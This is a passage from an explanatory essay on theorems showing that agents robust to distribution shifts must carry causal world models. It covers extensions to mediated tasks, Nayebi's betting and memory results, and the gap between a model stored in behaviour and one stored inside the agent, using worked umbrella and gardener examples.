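where Δ is the same difference under the intervention used for comparison. Here Q = 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and Δ = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the error is at most about 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. The error in p is the same size, because Q = 0.3 − p. *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, an online essay, derives a simpler form, in which the error is at most δ divided by the observed switching point. At a switching point of 0.45 this gives 0.067, which matches the worst case above.

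The commuter's small errors can hide weak causes. If clouds raised the chance of rain only from 0.58 to 0.60, the observer could not tell a real effect from the commuter's mistakes. Richens and Everitt's method then leaves the arrow out, so it can miss causes but does not add false ones. If δ is large enough, the observer can recover nothing. For example, a commuter who always takes the umbrella never has a regret above 0.3, whatever the weather machine does, but this behavior reveals nothing about the weather.

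The essay also identifies three conditions that the approximate proof seems to use without stating. The agent has to choose without randomness, its regret has to be small for each observation and not just on average, and its switching points have to be slightly shifted versions of the optimal ones. The last condition is unnecessary in the umbrella example. However erratically the commuter behaves when q is between 0.45 and 0.55, the commuter leaves the umbrella at home for between 45% and 55% of the values of q.

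A commuter whose choices are partly random can occasionally make the wrong choice far from the switching point and still keep the average loss at each q within 0.03. In the worst case, this commuter leaves the umbrella at home only 33.5% of the time across all values of q. An observer who took 0.335 as the switching point would infer a 90% chance of rain instead of 60%.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which influenced the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions were within the permitted regret. Even when the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method found the correct direction of influence in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. So in a very small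 graph, the method tolerates fairly large mistakes by the agent. The researchers programmed the agent's decisions from the true model, however, so the result is not evidence about trained networks.

### Actions that change the environment

In a mediated task, the agent's action affects the utility through the environment. Most of what a robot does changes its surroundings, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to mediated tasks, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their example is a robot in an industrial plant that moves around, handles tools and transforms products.

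Suppose moist soil adds 1 to a gardener's utility and watering subtracts 0.2. Unwatered soil stays dry, and watering makes it moist with an unknown probability m. The observer announces that someone else will soak the soil with probability 1 − q and leave it alone with probability q. Watering helps only if nobody else soaks the soil, so its expected net benefit is q × m − 0.2. This time, the observer can infer the effect of the gardener's own action from the switching point. If the gardener starts watering when q reaches 0.25, then m = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.

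The example also shows why the original proof needs changing. That proof compares the weather under study with an intervention that fixes every variable in the environment. If watering were free, the gardener would have no reason to prefer either decision once the soil's moisture was fixed, so the comparison would be uninformative.

Ceriscioli and Mohan give an algorithm that recovers causal knowledge from an agent's optimal policies and can use whatever the observer already knows about the graph. They demonstrate it in single-agent and multi-agent tasks. Under certain conditions, one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model, which they then use to derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment. They also apply the results to partially observed Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which an agent acts repeatedly but sees only part of the environment's state.

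### Bets in a fixed environment

The theorem's assumption is nearly as strong as its conclusion, since a causal model and robustness to described shifts each imply the other. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and others, acknowledges that assuming regret bounds under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with". It therefore assumes instead that an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in one fixed environment, and shows that the agent's policy then reveals approximately how actions change the environment's state.

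*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this work with selection theorems, which let us infer an agent's internal structure from how well it performs. These theorems allow the agent to make random choices and require only that its average regret over a family of tasks be low. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best attainable rate.

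Each task includes a bet. In the fully observed case, the agent bets on whether action a in state s will lead to state s′ at most k times in n attempts or more than k times, and must then carry out the attempts. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and n is 10. The best bet is "more than k" for every k from 0 to 5, and "at most k" from 6 upwards. Nayebi estimates the probability by counting the "more than k" bets, subtracting a half and dividing by n, which gives (6 − 0.5)/10 = 0.55.

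More attempts give a finer estimate. Averaged over all transitions, the error is at most

t/√n + (average regret)/c + a term that shrinks like 1/n

where t and c depend on how far from a coin flip a bet has to be before the analysis counts it as informative. One valid choice gives t = 1.73 and c = 0.67. With an average regret of 0.02, the first two terms then add up to 0.20 for 100 attempts and 0.05 for 10,000. For a single attempt the bound is useless, so an agent that only pursues immediate goals may need no accurate model.

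The result is causal only in the sense that, if choosing an action counts as an intervention, the agent's bets reveal the probability of each next state under that intervention. Nayebi describes this as the same level of causal knowledge that Richens and Everitt reach, but their model also covers interventions on the environment's own variables. Nayebi's theorem generally doesn't identify which parts of a state influence each other at the same moment. It also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, so an agent could satisfy it perfectly and still be unable to predict what happens if they change, for example because gravity doubles.

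The bets also don't reveal counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened under a different action. For example, a coin flip might decide whether one lamp comes on, whatever the position of its switch. In a second lamp, the coin flip might decide whether the switch works normally or in reverse. Both lamps have a 50% chance of being on in either switch position. But if the switch was down and the lamp was on, moving the switch up would have left the first lamp on and turned the second one off.

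### What the agent has to remember

Nayebi's other theorems cover agents that see only part of the state and have to rely on their history. Here, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. If one outcome has a 90% chance, an agent that backs the wrong side with probability w loses 0.89w of its attainable success. If the chance is 51%, it loses only 0.039w. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet well when one outcome is much more likely than the other, but its bets are almost unconstrained when the chances are nearly even.

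Simple bets do not reveal exact probabilities, since an agent should bet on an event whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi estimates them by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The umbrella method worked the same way, with the weather machine as the lottery. If ten lotteries have chances from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points, an agent that gives the event a 62% chance should prefer betting on it to entering any of the first six, so the estimate is 60%. For K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the typical error is therefore at most 5 percentage points if the agent bets perfectly, but an average regret of only 0.01 raises this limit to 15 points.

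The memory theorem bears most directly on representations. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but rain has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both must bet the same way, or with the same probabilities, after each. Its regret on this bet averages at least 0.44 over the two histories. Low regret rules out such a memory if the evaluation includes enough bets of this kind.

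If only 1% of the evaluation depends on telling the two histories apart, merging them adds 0.0044 to average regret, so an agent can merge them and still meet an average bound of 0.01. An average bound therefore lets the agent ignore a rare condition, much as a forecaster before 2020 could ignore whether people were allowed to leave the house. Richens and Everitt's regret bound has to hold under every shift, so rare shifts count as much as common ones.

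Nayebi derives several corollaries from the same argument. If the evaluation mixes regimes that require opposite confident bets after the same observation, memory must track the regime. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks, but the proof shows only that different regimes must lead to different memory states. If the tests fall into separate blocks, memory must preserve the distinctions that matter in each block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, although a single tangled latent could hold all of those distinctions without separate modules.

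### Training on one distribution, and robustness to a few shifts

None of these theorems implies that minimising prediction error on one distribution produces a causal model. A second commuter has learned exactly how often clouds and rain occur, separately and together, but believes that rain causes clouds. Either causal direction fits the same joint distribution, so this commuter predicts ordinary weather as well as the first. But when the machine clears the sky, the second commuter still expects a 50% chance of rain and takes the umbrella. Taking it gives a utility of 0.7, while leaving it at home would have given 0.9.

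Richens and Everitt draw the same conclusion about transfer learning, where a model trained on some data sources has to work on others. Guaranteeing low regret under every shift in features and labels requires knowing which influences which, and the training data may not reveal this. Unlabelled features from the shifted sources can help in principle, because if a known intervention on the label changes the distribution of the features, the label must influence them. They argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that this incentive is not enough if the data don't determine the model.

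Robustness to a few shifts requires much less knowledge. If the machine can only force clouds or clear the sky, the commuter only needs to know that the chance of rain is above 30% with forced clouds and below 30% with a cleared sky. Taking an umbrella only when clouds are forced has zero regret under both shifts, and it would be equally good if the true chances were 35% and 25%. The exact probabilities matter only because the theorem requires good decisions for every mixture. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to reveal a less complete model.

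The theorem doesn't conflict with Nastl and Hardt's finding that models using all available features did best across real data sources. Those models only had to handle particular, often mild, differences between sources, rather than every intervention on every variable.

### Detecting a shift without being told

Real agents seldom receive a description of what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that this only makes the agent's task harder. An agent that keeps its regret low without a description could do the same with one by ignoring it, so the necessity theorem still applies.

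The reply is correct, but it defends only the necessity theorem. A causal model is no longer sufficient, because it gives the consequences of each shift but doesn't identify which shift has occurred. Suppose the machine either forces rain or keeps the day dry, and the commuter isn't told which and doesn't look outside. Taking the umbrella with probability w gives a regret of 0.3w on dry days and 0.7(1 − w) on rainy ones. The worst-case regret is smallest at w = 0.7, where the regret is 0.21 in both cases. Knowing the weather's mechanisms cannot reduce it further. The necessity theorem implies little about such a commuter, since its conclusion is informative only when regret is small.

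Once the agent can observe its surroundings over time, it can infer the shift from its history, as the predictors did with hidden gravity. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents shifts as interventions on a causal model, and its agent keeps a joint belief about the environment's current state and which shift has occurred. The value of the best plan over a fixed number of steps remains piecewise linear and convex in this belief. Existing POMDP planning methods rely on that property, so they still work when the shift is unknown. But the agent makes its first decisions with little evidence, so some early regret is unavoidable.

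*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) identifies the same gap in the earlier theorems, which treat an agent as a function from a known task or shift to a policy. It proposes instead studying how an agent turns its history into memory. Nayebi's result on regimes is a step in that direction, but it covers only the regimes in the evaluation.

### Causal knowledge in behaviour and inside the agent

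Richens and Everitt write that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This means an observer can calculate either from the other, but it doesn't determine what the agent stores. One commuter might remember that forced clouds bring rain 60% of the time and work out each decision from that. Another might memorise only the switching points, 0.50, 0.78 and 0.60. They would behave identically under every mixture in the table, and the observer would recover the same causal model from both.

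The two commuters would act differently if the utilities changed. Suppose a lighter umbrella raises the utility of carrying one from 0.7 to 0.8. The first commuter can calculate that the switch between forced clouds and dry days should now come at 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. The second still switches at 0.50, even though the new answer can be derived from the memorised numbers. The successor representation had a similar weakness, because its learning rule did not calculate the separate links even though they could be calculated from the table.

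Richens and Everitt hope that researchers will be able to extract understandable causal models from capable controllers, such as those that manage fusion plasmas. This would require a controller that accepts descriptions of arbitrary interventions, but a plasma controller receives sensor readings. The researchers must also know the utility function and every relevant variable. The number of questions they must ask grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten yes-or-no variables and no prior knowledge of the graph, they have to find the probability that each variable is a yes under all 512 settings of the other nine, which means finding 5,120 switching points.

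Nayebi's memory theorem comes closer to describing the inside of an agent, because it requires certain histories to produce different internal states, but it doesn't determine how the agent encodes the difference. Nayebi also proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same evaluation, and each remembers only the distinctions that the evaluation requires, then each agent's memory must be a reversible recoding of the other's. That recoding can be arbitrarily complicated, so a linear probe that recovers the regime from one agent's memory may fail to recover it from the other's.
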